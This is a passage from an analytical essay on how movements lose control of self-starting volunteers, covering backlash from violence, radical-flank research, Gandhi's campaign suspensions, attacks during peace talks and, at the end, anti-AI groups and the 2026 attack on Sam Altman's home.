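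The evidence from Hamas only partly supports the theory. Rigterink cites an account by the political scientist Bryan Price in which a Hamas leader's imprisonment weakened the checks on who could carry out suicide bombings, and more attacks followed. But CREST Security Review (2024) describes the attack of 7 October 2023 as a coordinated operation by Hamas. The attack killed about 1,000 Israeli civilians and more than 350 soldiers on the first day. Strong control allowed Hamas to plan it and carry it out.

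Rigterink also cites a study by Jasko and LaFree of more than 1,300 members of radical groups in the United States, which found that leaders were less prone to violence than followers. This supports the theory, though leaders may also commit less violence because others do it for them.

A different objection is that groups with weak leaders may simply be weak, and weak groups may attack civilians because soldiers are harder to reach. Fortna (2023), in *Is Terrorism Really a Weapon of the Weak?*, found surprisingly little evidence for this. She studied terrorism by rebel groups, meaning deliberately indiscriminate attacks on civilians, such as bombing a bus or a market. According to her summary, *Is Terrorism a “Weapon of the Weak”?*, the study covered all rebel organisations from 1970 to 2013 and measured strength in many ways, including fighting capacity, popular support and control of territory.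 None of these measures consistently predicted terrorism. The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, the only recent rebels with air and naval forces, were notorious for terrorism.

Fortna's result supports Abrahms's argument by making it less likely that weakness explains the link between poor leadership and attacks on civilians. But it counts against his argument that junior members attack civilians partly because they lack resources, since poorly resourced groups do not seem to behave that way. Fortna concludes that fears of weakened groups lashing out with terrorism are misplaced. Rigterink's result need not contradict this, because a group can lose control of its members while keeping its weapons, money and territory.

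Restraint can also come from strategy. *Violent Competition and Terrorist Restraint* argues that groups fighting one another come to depend more on civilian support, and so aim a smaller share of their high-profile attacks at soft civilian targets. If so, a group may attack civilians less because its leaders face a new rival, even if they have no more control over their members than before.

Losing organisation can also reduce violence overall. *Splinter groups less violent than parent organizations* (Robinson and Crenshaw, 2023) summarises research by Kaitlyn Robinson and Iris Malone, who found that splinter groups carry out fewer attacks than the groups they left. For example, two factions that broke away from Jemaah Islamiyah in Indonesia could not match its level of violence. Robinson and Malone attribute this to lower capacity, since the factions were no less motivated. Their finding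 concerns the amount of violence, so a splinter group could still direct a larger share of its attacks at civilians.

Researchers still disagree about whether killing leaders reduces violence. *Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (2022), which evaluates the campaign in Pakistan using captured al-Qaeda documents, reports that some scholars think such killings harm groups considerably, while others see more drawbacks than benefits. Rigterink's comparison can't settle this, because it shows that more attacks followed a hit than a miss, but not how much violence there would have been if the United States had never flown drones over Pakistan.

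### What does this imply about lone volunteers?

Rigterink's study measures what happens when followers lose a leader who could restrain them. Self-starting volunteers never had such a leader, so a leader's death takes no supervision away from them. The closest comparison in her data is groups without strong central control, whose attacks did not clearly rise after a leader's death. But she had few strikes to study, and even a loosely run group has commanders and members who know one another.

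Studies that compare groups with different amounts of control may be more relevant, because leaders have the least control over volunteers. Abrahms also reports that operatives become more inclined to attack civilians as they travel further from their leaders. If this trend extended to people who have never met a leader, volunteers would be more likely than any affiliate to attack civilians. Whether it does depends on why junior members behave as they do.

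Abrahms's three reasons apply to volunteers to different degrees. A volunteer can't earn promotion in a group he doesn't belong to, although he might want fame, or want Islamic State to claim his attack after his death. He usually has fewer resources than a junior member, which should push him towards softer targets if Abrahms is right about resources. He also has less experience and nobody to tell him which attacks would damage the cause. But having fewer resources also limits the damage he can do, as Mullins's figures on unaffiliated attackers suggest.

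A leader's death may affect volunteers less than it affects members. His speeches keep circulating, as Anwar al-Awlaki's did after an American drone strike killed him in 2011. But he can no longer disavow an attack in his name or tell new volunteers that he has changed his mind.

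## What does the backlash cost a movement?

Backlash is the part of agency loss that harms a movement's other members. Suppose the campaigners against the new road spend two years collecting 10,000 signatures. Then one of them, acting alone, throws a brick through a contractor's window and injures a worker. Most people in the town know nothing about how the campaign works, only that somebody who opposes the road hurt a man, and many will think worse of everyone who opposes it. Without needing anyone's permission, the volunteer has lost the campaign support that other people took two years to build.

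The backlash can hurt the campaign in three ways. Some people who signed may regret it and lose sympathy for the campaign. The council may ban protests near the site, which will also apply to campaigners who have never broken anything. Some campaigners may leave because they dislike the association or can't take the new risks.

Muñoz and Anduiza (2019), in *'If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd'*, explain why blame for violence spreads to the whole movement. People support a movement partly because they can identify with its protesters, and violence makes this harder. Most people also don't follow a movement closely enough to know who belongs to which wing, so they can't blame only the violent one.

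### Jordan after the Amman bombings

In 2005, 61% of Muslims in Jordan said they had confidence in bin Laden to do the right thing in world affairs. Zarqawi's group bombed hotels in Amman that November, and in 2006 the figure was 24%, according to Pew Research Center's *Osama bin Laden Largely Discredited Among Muslim Publics in Recent Years* (2011).

Al-Qaeda's leaders had been urging Zarqawi to show more restraint. Pew asked about bin Laden, so the answers show how much of the blame for Zarqawi's actions fell on al-Qaeda's top leader.

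Bin Laden never won back the support he had lost in Jordan. The share of Jordanians with confidence in him was 20% in 2007 (Heimlich, 2007, *Jordanians with Confidence in Bin Laden*), 28% in 2009 (Horowitz, 2009), and 13% in the last poll before his death.

Bin Laden was losing support elsewhere too, so the bombings may not explain the whole drop. In Indonesia, confidence in him fell from 58% in 2003 to 35% in 2005. WorldPublicOpinion's *Large and Growing Numbers of Muslims Reject Terrorism, Bin Laden* (2006) describes a similar shift in several countries. Jordanian opinion could also change without a bombing in Amman, as it did between 2010 and 2011, when the share with a favourable view of al-Qaeda fell from 34% to 15%.

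But before the bombings, Jordanians' confidence in bin Laden had been rising, from 55% in 2003 to 60% in 2005. Those figures come from WWRN's *Poll Finds Less Support for Terrorism* and differ by a point from Pew's later ones. Over roughly the same period, the share of Jordanians who thought suicide bombing was often or sometimes justified rose from 43% to 57%. In the Palestinian territories, 57% still had confidence in bin Laden in 2007, compared with 20% in Jordan. A general decline could explain some of Jordan's 37-point fall, but probably not most of it. Some Jordanians may also have kept their opinion but become less willing to tell an interviewer.

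### Riots in Barcelona

Pew's two polls were a year apart, and much else happened in between. Muñoz and Anduiza had a better comparison, because they were already surveying 1,500 people in Barcelona when riots broke out there in May 2016.

The survey included a question about 15-M, a Spanish movement against austerity that began in May 2011 with occupations of city squares and had been almost entirely nonviolent. On 23 May 2016 police evicted squatters from a former bank where a local chapter of 15-M used to meet. Protests against the eviction turned into several nights of riots, with burning barricades, damaged property and dozens of injuries. Nobody had planned the interviews around the riots, so the answers given before them show roughly what people interviewed later would have said without the violence.

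Support for 15-M was 65% among people surveyed before the riots and 55% among those surveyed after. When Muñoz and Anduiza adjusted for differences between the two groups, including how hard people were to reach, they estimated a loss of about 12 percentage points. Support for unrelated movements did not fall, so it is less likely that people had turned against protest in general.

The riots reduced support for 15-M unevenly. Muñoz and Anduiza used people's votes in the 2015 general election as a rough guide to how they had felt about the movement. Support fell by about 7 points among voters for the parties closest to 15-M, by 13 among voters for right-wing and centre-right parties, and by more than 15 among centre-left voters and people who hadn't voted for any party. The movement therefore lost the most support among people it might have won over. Support held up better among its core supporters,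 so an activist who talked mainly to them could easily have concluded that the riots had done no damage.

Muñoz and Anduiza can't separate the effect of the riots from the effects of the eviction, the police response and politicians' statements. People interviewed within three days of the outbreak showed no clear change in support, so opinion seems to have shifted as news coverage built up. Support showed no sign of recovering, but the survey ended less than three weeks after the eviction. The loss is striking because few people outside the movement are likely to have known that the squat had any connection with 15-M.

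### The killing of David Gunn

The American anti-abortion movement is a good example of the other two costs. Its best-known direct-action group, Operation Rescue, organised mass sit-ins, which its members called "rescues", at the doors of abortion clinics. Participants would not move, but they let the police drag them away. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, police made more than 11,000 arrests at 188 blockades in 1988, and there were 201 blockades in 1989.

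In March 1993 an anti-abortion demonstrator, Michael Griffin, shot and killed Dr. David Gunn during a protest outside a clinic in Pensacola, Florida. Almost all the large anti-abortion groups condemned the killing. Christianity Today's *Abortion Florida Murder Brings New Challenges for Prolifers* (1993) quotes an Operation Rescue spokesman, Patrick Mahoney, who complained that people were unfairly linking his group to it. But the director of another group, Rescue America, called Gunn's death "unfortunate" and then pointed out how many abortions it had prevented that day.

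In July 1994 a former pastor named Paul Hill killed another doctor, John Britton, and his escort, James Barrett, at a second Pensacola clinic. Hill did not belong to a rescue group. He had become known by phoning a television talk show two days after Gunn's death and then defending such killings on air. Movement leaders had tried to talk him out of his views, and his church had excommunicated him. According to Christianity Today's *Florida Shootings Stifle Pro-lifers* (1994), 14 anti-abortion organisations held a joint press conference on the day of the killings to condemn them.

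The government investigated the wider anti-abortion movement. The attorney general sent federal marshals to guard a dozen clinics and set up a task force to look for a national conspiracy. A congressman suggested that the FBI infiltrate anti-abortion groups. The task force closed in early 1997, when its prosecutors concluded that they could not prove a conspiracy, according to *Abortion Clinics* (1998), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

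### A law that fell on peaceful protesters

Within weeks of Gunn's death, congressional panels had advanced three bills that the movement opposed. One would have created a right to abortion in federal law. It had reportedly stalled only a week before the shooting, and it never passed. Another became the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances (FACE) Act, which President Clinton signed in May 1994. The killing sped that law up and probably made it easier to pass, but a congressman had introduced the bill before Gunn's death.

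Murder was already a crime, but FACE added heavy federal penalties for violence at clinics. It also covered people who simply sat in a doorway, and a first offence of nonviolent obstruction could now bring six months in prison and a $10,000 fine. Operation Rescue's members, whom no court had ever convicted of clinic violence, therefore bore some of the consequences of what Griffin did.

The National Abortion Federation's *2015 Violence and Disruption Statistics* (2016) show what happened to the blockades. The federation, which represents abortion providers, counts arrests, so one person can appear several times.

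| Year | Blockades | Arrests at blockades | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 34 | 1,363 | Operation Rescue closes its headquarters |
| 1991 | 41 | 3,885 | Six-week campaign in Wichita, Kansas |
| 1992 | 83 | 2,580 | |
| 1993 | 66 | 1,236 | Griffin kills Gunn |
| 1994 | 25 | 217 | FACE becomes law; Hill kills Britton and Barrett |
| 1995 | 5 | 54 | |
| 1996 | 7 | 65 | |

Operation Rescue had been in serious trouble for years before Gunn's killing, so this table is not proof that the killing destroyed the group. Salon (1999) reports that police arrested more than 12,000 anti-abortion demonstrators in 1989, so arrests had fallen by almost nine-tenths by 1990. Women's organisations had repeatedly sued the group and bankrupted some of its regional chapters. Christianity Today's *Operation Rescue HQ Closed* (1990) describes a debt of $70,000 and mounting court fines.

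Blockades then recovered for a time, and in 1993 there were still almost twice as many as in 1990. The steepest fall came in 1994 and 1995, which fits the new penalties better than shame over the killing. GAO interviewed representatives of 42 clinics that had suffered badly before the law. Blockades had affected 27 of them in the two years before FACE, but only six between April 1996 and March 1998. Representatives of 35 clinics gave FACE some of the credit. Conditions at these clinics would probably have improved somewhat anyway, because abortion rights groups had picked them for how badly they had suffered. Protesters also faced other legal pressures, including a June 1994 Supreme Court ruling that upheld protest-free zones around clinics. Picketing, which FACE protects as long as it is peaceful and doesn't obstruct anyone, continued at all 42 clinics.

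### Who left?

The movement lost both moderates and militants. After Gunn's death, militant leaders met in Chicago to discuss the movement's future. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremist groups, the meeting turned into an argument about violence and led to a hard-line breakaway group. Many of the group's members had been prominent in Operation Rescue, and many of its leaders signed a statement that called killing abortion doctors justifiable.

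The movement was also losing moderates. Many ministers and priests had never liked the blockades, and Gunn's death made their doubts more pressing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Abortion Foes Plot Low-Key Strategy After Court Rulings* (1994) describes Mahoney sending 10,000 letters to activists to rebuild relations with other Christians. He planned to invite clergy to pray outside clinics, which he expected them to prefer to a rescue.

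Repression may also make a movement more violent if it drives out peaceful members while violent ones stay. A representative of one anti-abortion organisation told GAO that FACE had this effect. Garfinkel's argument that moderates leave leaderless movements would predict something similar. The National Abortion Federation counts one killing in 1993, four in 1994, none in the next three years and two in 1998. These figures don't clearly support the claim, but with so few cases, a real effect would be hard to see.

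The legal consequences lasted about thirty years. In 2025 President Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under FACE, and the Justice Department said it would enforce the law at abortion clinics only in "extraordinary circumstances", according to the National Abortion Federation's *2025 Violence & Disruption Report*. That November, Ms. Magazine's *Arrests in Memphis as Antiabortion Training Camp Sparks New Era* (2025) described activists training for blockades again. The backlash of the 1990s did lasting damage to blockades as a tactic and to the people who used them, but it did not stop the movement from achieving its main legal aim in 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had established a constitutional right to abortion.

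### Did the violence gain anything?

Sympathisers might accept the backlash if the violence worked. Jacobson and Royer (2010), in *Aftershocks*, tested whether it did by comparing each targeted county before and after an attack on American abortion providers. Their data covered more than 300 arsons, bombings, acid attacks and murders between 1973 and 2003.

After an attack, abortions in the county fell by 8–9% and the number of providers by 6–9%, and both stayed lower for several years. The declines were nearly ten times as large after murders, though there were too few murders to measure this precisely. But most of the women seem to have gone elsewhere. Abortions in neighbouring counties rose enough to offset about two-thirds of the decline, and Jacobson and Royer couldn't rule out that they offset all of it. Births to women in the targeted counties rose by only about 1% between seven and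 eleven months after an attack, then returned to normal.

They conclude that the attackers ultimately failed to obstruct the market for abortions. But the attacks did frighten staff and force women to travel, so someone who wanted only that might count them as a success.

Political scientists have debated for two decades whether terrorism achieves political aims. Abrahms has long argued that attacks on civilians rarely win concessions. Fortna's work on civil wars suggests that rebels who use terrorism are less likely to get what they want, although their wars tend to last longer. But a study by Gould and Klor, cited by Jacobson and Royer, found that Israelis in areas hit by Palestinian attacks became more willing to give up territory. If Abrahms and Fortna are broadly right, a volunteer's attack on civilians usually brings the movement few gains to offset the backlash.

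### Can extremists make moderates look reasonable?

There is a serious case that extremists sometimes help their movement. A radical flank is a wing of a movement with more extreme tactics or aims than the rest. It might make moderates look reasonable by contrast, or unreasonable by association, as the brick-thrower does to the road campaign.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, using two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The first used either peaceful or radical tactics, while the second was moderate and was described the same way to everyone. In the animal rights version, the radicals blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat lorries and in some cases advocated violence. In the climate version, they damaged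 fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

Participants who had read about radical tactics supported the moderate group more. They also saw it as less radical and identified with it more, as the contrast explanation predicts. It made little difference whether the first group's aims were radical. The gain in support was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. In the animal rights version, radical tactics reduced support for the first group about four times as much as they increased support for the moderate group. But Simpson and colleagues found no loss of support for the broader cause.

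They note that their design may favour this result because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. After a longer gap, people might remember only that animal rights activists throw blood at lorries. A movement's opponents also usually try to link such groups, which nobody did in the experiments.

The best real-world test comes from Britain, where the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, had the same 1,415 people surveyed before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have increased their support for Friends of the Earth. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the finding in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate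 Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

The United Nations climate conference COP27 opened the day before the blockades began and could have raised support for any climate group. Social Change Lab doubts that the conference explains the whole result, because growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with warmer feelings towards Friends of the Earth but not with more support for climate policies. The association with policy support was slightly negative, though not statistically significant. There were also weak signs of polarisation, with sceptics becoming more sceptical and supporters more supportive. The blockades may therefore have helped a moderate organisation without increasing support for the policies it campaigns for.

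Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether support for the cause falls. The largest is *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, in which a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax. The extreme actions did not increase support for a more moderate group.

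By contrast, Joly found that people disliked mass obstruction by climate activists but did not significantly change their view of the activists' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports a similar result from two smaller studies in Australia and Britain. Activists who blockaded and spray-painted property lost sympathy, but the researchers found no evidence that the wider movement did.

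### What separates help from harm?

How badly an act hurts people probably matters most. The studies that found gains for moderates covered blocked roads, damaged property and, at worst, stones thrown at cars. Nobody has found a comparable gain after a killing, and in Jordan and Pensacola, where people died, the losses were heavy. An attack on somebody's home, such as the 2026 attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is violence against people, so studies of motorway blockades provide little evidence about its likely effect.

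But a movement's support doesn't depend only on whether it is violent. In *The Radical Flank*, participants read invented newspaper articles about protest movements, some of which had a violent wing. In one of its two experiments, the violent wing increased support for the moderates. In the French experiment, a movement could lose support even when nobody was hurt.

It also matters whether the public can tell the factions apart. Friends of the Earth and Just Stop Oil have different names, spokespeople and habits, so people angry about a traffic jam can blame Just Stop Oil without blaming Friends of the Earth. Most people did not see the Barcelona rioters as separate from 15-M, and 15-M lost support. Social Change Lab suggests that radical flanks may help mainly in large movements, where the distinction between factions is clear.

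A volunteer who acts alone has no organisation of his own to absorb the blame, and the public may know only which cause he acted for. After Hill's killings, anti-abortion leaders called him a disturbed loner and said he was not part of their movement, while their opponents talked of a national conspiracy. Journalists' choice of words probably affects which description people accept. *Do Words Matter* (Testori, 2026) found that media framing and activists' tactics were both associated with how people judged climate activism.

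The civil rights movement of the 1960s shows that militancy can help a movement raise money while hurting its allies in elections. Social Change Lab cites research by Haines, who found that white donors gave more to moderate black organisations as more radical ones emerged. Muñoz and Anduiza cite Wasow's finding that violent protests in the same decade reduced support for the Democratic Party, perhaps by enough to decide the 1968 election.

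Nearly all the research in favour of radical flanks measures opinion, usually within days or minutes. It can't show whether a legislature will pass a law like FACE the following year. A moderate group could gain a few points in a survey after a volunteer's attack and still see its own peaceful tactics made a federal crime.

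## Can a leader choose when followers act and when they stop?

A volunteer who does something the leader would approve of can still ruin a plan by doing it at the wrong time. The leader of the road campaign might want a loud protest if talks with the council collapse, but the same protest the day before an agreement could cause the collapse. Bad timing can therefore cause agency loss even when followers share the leader's views on targets and methods.

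Leaders also find it easier to start action than to stop it. Suppose 10,000 people are willing to act and the leader needs 100. His call to act succeeds if 1% respond. If he then tells them to stop and 99% hold back, 100 people still act, as many as he originally wanted. They will include people who never heard the message to stop, and probably also the most eager, who least wanted to be told to stop.

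Mohandas Gandhi faced both problems in India. He suspended mass campaigns against British rule in 1919 and 1922 because of violence, but continued one in 1930 despite it. He had far more control than a leader who relies only on self-starting volunteers, because from 1920 he could work through the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, which had local committees and enrolled volunteers.

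### The suspension of 1919

In the spring of 1919 Gandhi called a national *hartal*, a day when people close their shops and stop work, to protest against a new security law. He then postponed it from 30 March to 6 April. Gandhi recalls in his *Autobiography* that the telegram about the postponement reached Delhi too late. Delhi held its *hartal* on the original date, and police fired on the procession, causing a number of casualties.

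The 6 April protest in Bombay went well. Volunteers sold banned books in the street, and some buyers emptied their pockets for a single copy. The next morning Gandhi held a meeting for people who wanted to pledge support for Hindu-Muslim unity and Indian-made goods, and only a handful came. He concluded that people liked exciting work and disliked quiet, constructive effort.

A few days later police stopped Gandhi on his way to the Punjab and sent him back to Bombay, where news of his arrest had brought out an angry crowd. The city's police commissioner told him that people would quickly be drawn to disobeying the law but would not understand the duty to stay peaceful. Gandhi disagreed, but said he would suspend the campaign if he came to believe the commissioner was right. In Ahmedabad, meanwhile, mill workers had heard a false rumour that his colleague Anasuya Sarabhai had also been arrested,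 and they rioted and killed a sergeant.

Gandhi fasted for three days and suspended the campaign. Some supporters objected that mass civil disobedience would be impossible if he required peace everywhere first. He replied that anyone who led people into it had to be able to keep them within limits.

Gandhi called his mistake a "Himalayan miscalculation". He thought people were fit to break an unjust law only if they normally obeyed laws willingly, and not from fear of punishment, and he had called on the public to disobey before teaching them this. His remedy was a corps of trained volunteers who would explain the rules to everybody else. But few people enrolled, some recruits didn't train regularly, and the number of new recruits soon dwindled.

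### Chauri Chaura and the Bardoli resolutions

Gandhi's next campaign, non-cooperation, was a boycott of British courts, schools and cloth. He planned to follow it with mass civil disobedience, including a refusal to pay land tax. It would start in Bardoli, a rural area of Gujarat whose people he considered the most peaceful in India. He postponed it after riots in Bombay in November 1921. On 1 February 1922 he notified the Viceroy, the head of the British government in India, that it would begin.

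Three days later a procession passed the police station at Chauri Chaura, a village in Gorakhpur district, hundreds of miles from Bardoli. According to the account Gandhi received and published, collected in *The Collected Works of Mahatma Gandhi* (1966), constables abused some stragglers, the crowd came back, and the constables fired until they ran out of ammunition. They retreated into the station. The crowd set fire to it and killed them as they came out. Gandhi put the number of dead policemen at 21. He first wrote that the crowd included some Congress volunteers, and later reported a claim that no volunteer had taken part in the killing.

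On 10 February he asked the workers who had gathered at Bardoli whether to go ahead. All but three said yes, arguing that retreating so soon after an ultimatum would disgrace the country. Over the next two days the Congress Working Committee, the party's executive, met there and passed the resolutions he wanted.

The resolutions suspended mass civil disobedience everywhere and told farmers to pay any taxes they had withheld. They ended processions held only to defy government bans, and allowed picketing only at liquor shops, by people of known good character. Local branches had to remove from their lists any volunteer who did not keep the Congress pledge. The pledge required nonviolence and homespun clothing, and Hindus also had to reject untouchability. Members were to spend their time on spinning, schools and temperance work. Later that month the party's larger governing committee approved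 the resolutions with little change, despite what Gandhi called "a hurricane of opposition".

Gandhi's order to stop worked. Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, was in prison at the time. He writes in his autobiography that civil resistance stopped and non-cooperation "wilted away". Gandhi could stop people because Congress branches passed on his instructions, but he was not sure he could stop everyone. Just before the Working Committee met, he wrote to organisers of a tax strike in Guntur, in south-eastern India. He said he would be glad if the region stopped, but would not mind if it could not, provided it had complete control over violence.

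### What did the halt cost?

Nehru estimates that courts had sent about 30,000 people to prison for the campaign in December and January. Gandhi now wrote that Congress could no longer press for their release, and some of his correspondents accused him of betraying them. The government regained the initiative and arrested him a few weeks later, and a court sentenced him to six years in prison.

Nehru also thinks that stopping the movement so suddenly may have contributed to the riots between Hindus and Muslims in the following years. But Muslims had joined the campaign largely to defend the caliphate, the religious office held by the Ottoman sultan, and Nayyar, in *Mahatma Gandhi*, links the riots to their disappointment when Turkey's new rulers expelled the caliph.

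Nearly all the other prominent Congress leaders resented the decision. Nehru objected that if one remote village could end a national struggle, a few rash people could do so at any time, and so could government agents posing as supporters. Violence somewhere is likely even when the risk in each place is small. If each of 200 districts independently had a 1% chance of a deadly riot in a given month, there would be about an 87% chance that a leader who had promised to stop after any violence would have to do so that month.

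Gandhi answered that Bardoli could not succeed without cooperation from the rest of India. He compared Chauri Chaura to a grain of arsenic in a pot of milk.

Gandhi is usually said to have stopped the movement on principle. The editors of his collected works write that the decision proved nonviolence was an article of faith for him. Nehru came to think that Chauri Chaura was only the last straw. He writes that with most of the experienced leaders in prison, discipline was disappearing and any unknown man could take charge of a local committee. In his view, if the movement had gone on, violence would have spread and the government would have crushed it. National Herald's *As 2020 marks the centenary of non-cooperation movement* (2020), a selection by the historian Mridula Mukherjee, sets these passages against the criticism that Gandhi stopped a movement that was still strong.

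Nehru wrote with more than a decade of hindsight, but Gandhi's letters at the time support him. A week after the halt, Gandhi told Nehru that Gorakhpur district had enrolled 36,000 volunteers, of whom fewer than 100 met the terms of the pledge. He had also received complaints from Calcutta, Allahabad, the Punjab and elsewhere that volunteers were becoming threatening, and he admitted that he had ignored a warning from riots in Madras in January. *Gandhi and Anarchy*, by his opponent Nair (1922), has an appendix listing riots and other incidents by province, date and place.

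The halt served other purposes too. On 9 February Gandhi had agreed with a group of moderates seeking talks with the government to advise Congress to stop mass civil disobedience until the end of the year. In two of the Bardoli resolutions, Congress told tenants to pay their rents and assured landlords that it did not intend to attack their legal rights. Chauri Chaura determined the timing of the decision, but the collapse of discipline was probably the stronger reason for it.

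### The Salt March

Gandhi began the 1930 civil disobedience campaign with a few people he knew. *Mahatma* (Tendulkar, 1951) quotes him telling students in January that he relied on strength of character, not numbers. He also controlled the pace. Before Congress held meetings across India on 26 January to demand independence, he told supporters that civil disobedience would not start that day.

On 12 March 1930 Gandhi set out for the coast with companions from his ashram, the religious community where he lived, to break the law that gave the government a monopoly on salt. He had also proposed making illegal salt in 1919, but that time he invited the public to do it in their own homes. According to *Gandhi's Campaign*, a newspaper report from April 1930, he reached the village of Dandi with 80 followers. Civil disobedience began across the country on 6 April, when he broke the salt law at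 Dandi.

A later volume of *The Collected Works of Mahatma Gandhi* (1971) contains his speeches and interviews from these weeks. The night before the march, he asked that while he was still on the road, people not go beyond the authority Congress had given him. He also gave instructions for after his arrest, when he could no longer direct anyone. People were to obey their local leaders. Where there were none, even a handful of believers could act if they had enough confidence and kept to truth and nonviolence.

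This last instruction let people act almost as self-starting volunteers, but he had given them something simple to do. They could make untaxed salt, carry it away from the shore, or buy and sell it. They did not have to decide whom to target, and a mistake was unlikely to hurt anybody.

Gandhi also changed his rule about violence. He told an interviewer that he used to want control over violent forces before he began a campaign, but now thought that only a nonviolent campaign in progress could control them. *The History of the Congress* also argues against waiting, on the grounds that people learn moral discipline by doing, as they learn a manual skill.

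Violence broke out in Karachi, Calcutta, Peshawar and Chittagong. The Auckland Star's *Gandhi's Arrest* (1930) reports that a raid at Chittagong left 13 people dead, that 30 of the raiders were still at large, and that papers in a dead man's pocket described a plan for a large-scale attack on Europeans. Gandhi condemned the violence but refused to stop the campaign. On 4 May he wrote to the Viceroy that he accepted no responsibility for it beyond what every human being bears for the acts of others. In 1922 he had called himself the person most responsible for what the crowd did in Gorakhpur.

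| | 1919 | 1922 | 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was to go first | Anyone who answered a national call | The people of one area, Bardoli | About 80 companions |
| Training | Almost none until after the riots | Preparation in Bardoli; elsewhere a pledge that many volunteers ignored | Life in the ashram; several years of work by Congress among the public |
| Pace | The whole country on one day | One area, while the rest stayed peaceful | A march of more than three weeks, then the whole country |
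| Response to violence | Suspend | Suspend everywhere | Condemn it and continue |

Nehru was pleased with the new rule because it took away the veto that had worried him in 1922. He describes the campaigns of 1930 and 1932 as powerful and organised, and gives much of the credit to the years of training. Arrests also seem to have had a different effect in 1930 than in 1919, when news of Gandhi's arrest and a rumour of Sarabhai's helped set off riots. According to a 1930 message by Gandhi, which the Satyagraha Foundation has republished as *Message to India*, police arrested one popular leader after another in Gujarat and people remained perfectly nonviolent. But he wrote the message to encourage his followers.

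Three campaigns can't show which change mattered most, because Gandhi changed the selection, the training and the pace together. The salt tax was also a grievance that almost everyone shared. Under the new rule, people who rejected his methods could no longer make him stop, but they still acted when they liked, so the rule did not prevent violence.

### Cells that would not wait

Unlike Gandhi, the leaders of the Syrian Islamist revolt of 1979 to 1982 were abroad, and local cells kept making attacks that the leaders opposed. Shapiro notes that jihadists, in their own accounts of the fight against the Syrian government, dwell on how secrecy cut fighters off from the public. A cell cut off in this way could not easily judge for itself whether it was the right time to act.

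Shapiro covers the case briefly and relies on one captured document. He does not say which attacks the leaders opposed or whether waiting would have helped them.

### Attacks during peace talks

Bad timing can do the most harm when a leader is negotiating, because he is promising the other side that his followers will stop. In *Sabotaging the Peace*, Kydd and Walter (2002) argue that extremists understand this and use violence strategically, exploiting the uncertainty between the moderates on each side who are trying to reach an agreement. An attack makes one side wonder whether the other side's leader is unwilling or unable to control his extremists. Kydd and Walter use a game-theoretic model to work out when such attacks will succeed.

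A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why the uncertainty matters. A rebel leader promises a government that there will be no attacks during talks. The government thinks there is an 80% chance that he is honest. If he is honest, he tries to prevent attacks and succeeds with probability c, which measures his control over his followers. If he is dishonest, he lets an attack happen. After an attack, the government should put the chance that he is honest at

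0.8(1 − c) / [0.8(1 − c) + 0.2]

| Illustrative leader | Chance he is honest, before and after an attack | Chance his promise holds, before and after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong control (c = 0.9) | 80%, then 29% | 72%, then 26% |
| Weak control (c = 0.3) | 80%, then 74% | 24%, then 22% |

The last column is the chance that the leader is honest multiplied by the chance that an honest leader could keep the peace. An attack ruins the strong leader's reputation for honesty, because the government reasons that he could have prevented it. The weak leader keeps his reputation for honesty, but even if the government were certain he was honest, it could expect him to keep the peace only 30% of the time.

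An honest leader is worst off if his control is weak and the government believes it is strong. His followers will attack 70% of the time, and the government will take each attack as evidence of bad faith. If he explains that he can't control them, he admits that he can't deliver what he is offering.

A leader gains little by condemning an attack by his followers, since a dishonest leader would condemn it too. He is more convincing if he makes a sacrifice, such as handing over the attackers or giving up a campaign. In 1922, after protesters killed policemen, Gandhi asked who would control the killers if the campaign at Bardoli succeeded and the British left. He halted the campaign, which showed that he was willing to stop his followers and that most of them would obey. The British arrested him anyway, so a leader who proves his control may still not get a deal.

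A settlement can survive attacks. In August 1998, four months after the Good Friday Agreement, a republican splinter group bombed the town of Omagh in the deadliest single attack of Northern Ireland's conflict, but the agreement held. It probably helped that the bombers had already broken with the republicans who negotiated it, so few people thought the negotiators had ordered the attack.

Violence may also help start negotiations. Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, notes that earlier research had not examined whether groups use terrorism for this purpose, and offers a theory of how terrorism could persuade a government to negotiate. If the theory is right, a leader may need his followers to stop just after their attacks have seemed to work, when they have the most reason to think that further attacks would gain them more.

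## How do open protest movements limit what volunteers do in their name?

A protest group that opposes violence can publish its rules, train people in public and call the police about a worrying member. The security-control trade-off therefore hardly affects it, whereas al-Qaeda's leaders risked discovery whenever they told a follower what they wanted. But open protest groups grow by letting almost anyone join, and they have little control over a supporter who decides to act alone.

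Groups campaigning against AI development had to test most of the available safeguards between November 2025 and April 2026. They had rules on who could join and what members could do, moderated their online forums, and expelled people. A member of one group warned the police about a founder. The two best-known groups publicly disavowed an attack after it happened.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

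Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set a gate alight. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. They accuse him of throwing the device, then going to OpenAI's headquarters and threatening to burn it down. According to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), state prosecutors charged him with offences including attempted arson and the attempted murders of Altman and a security guard. Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. The authorities say he was carrying a document that warned of "our impending extinction" from AI and threatened Altman.

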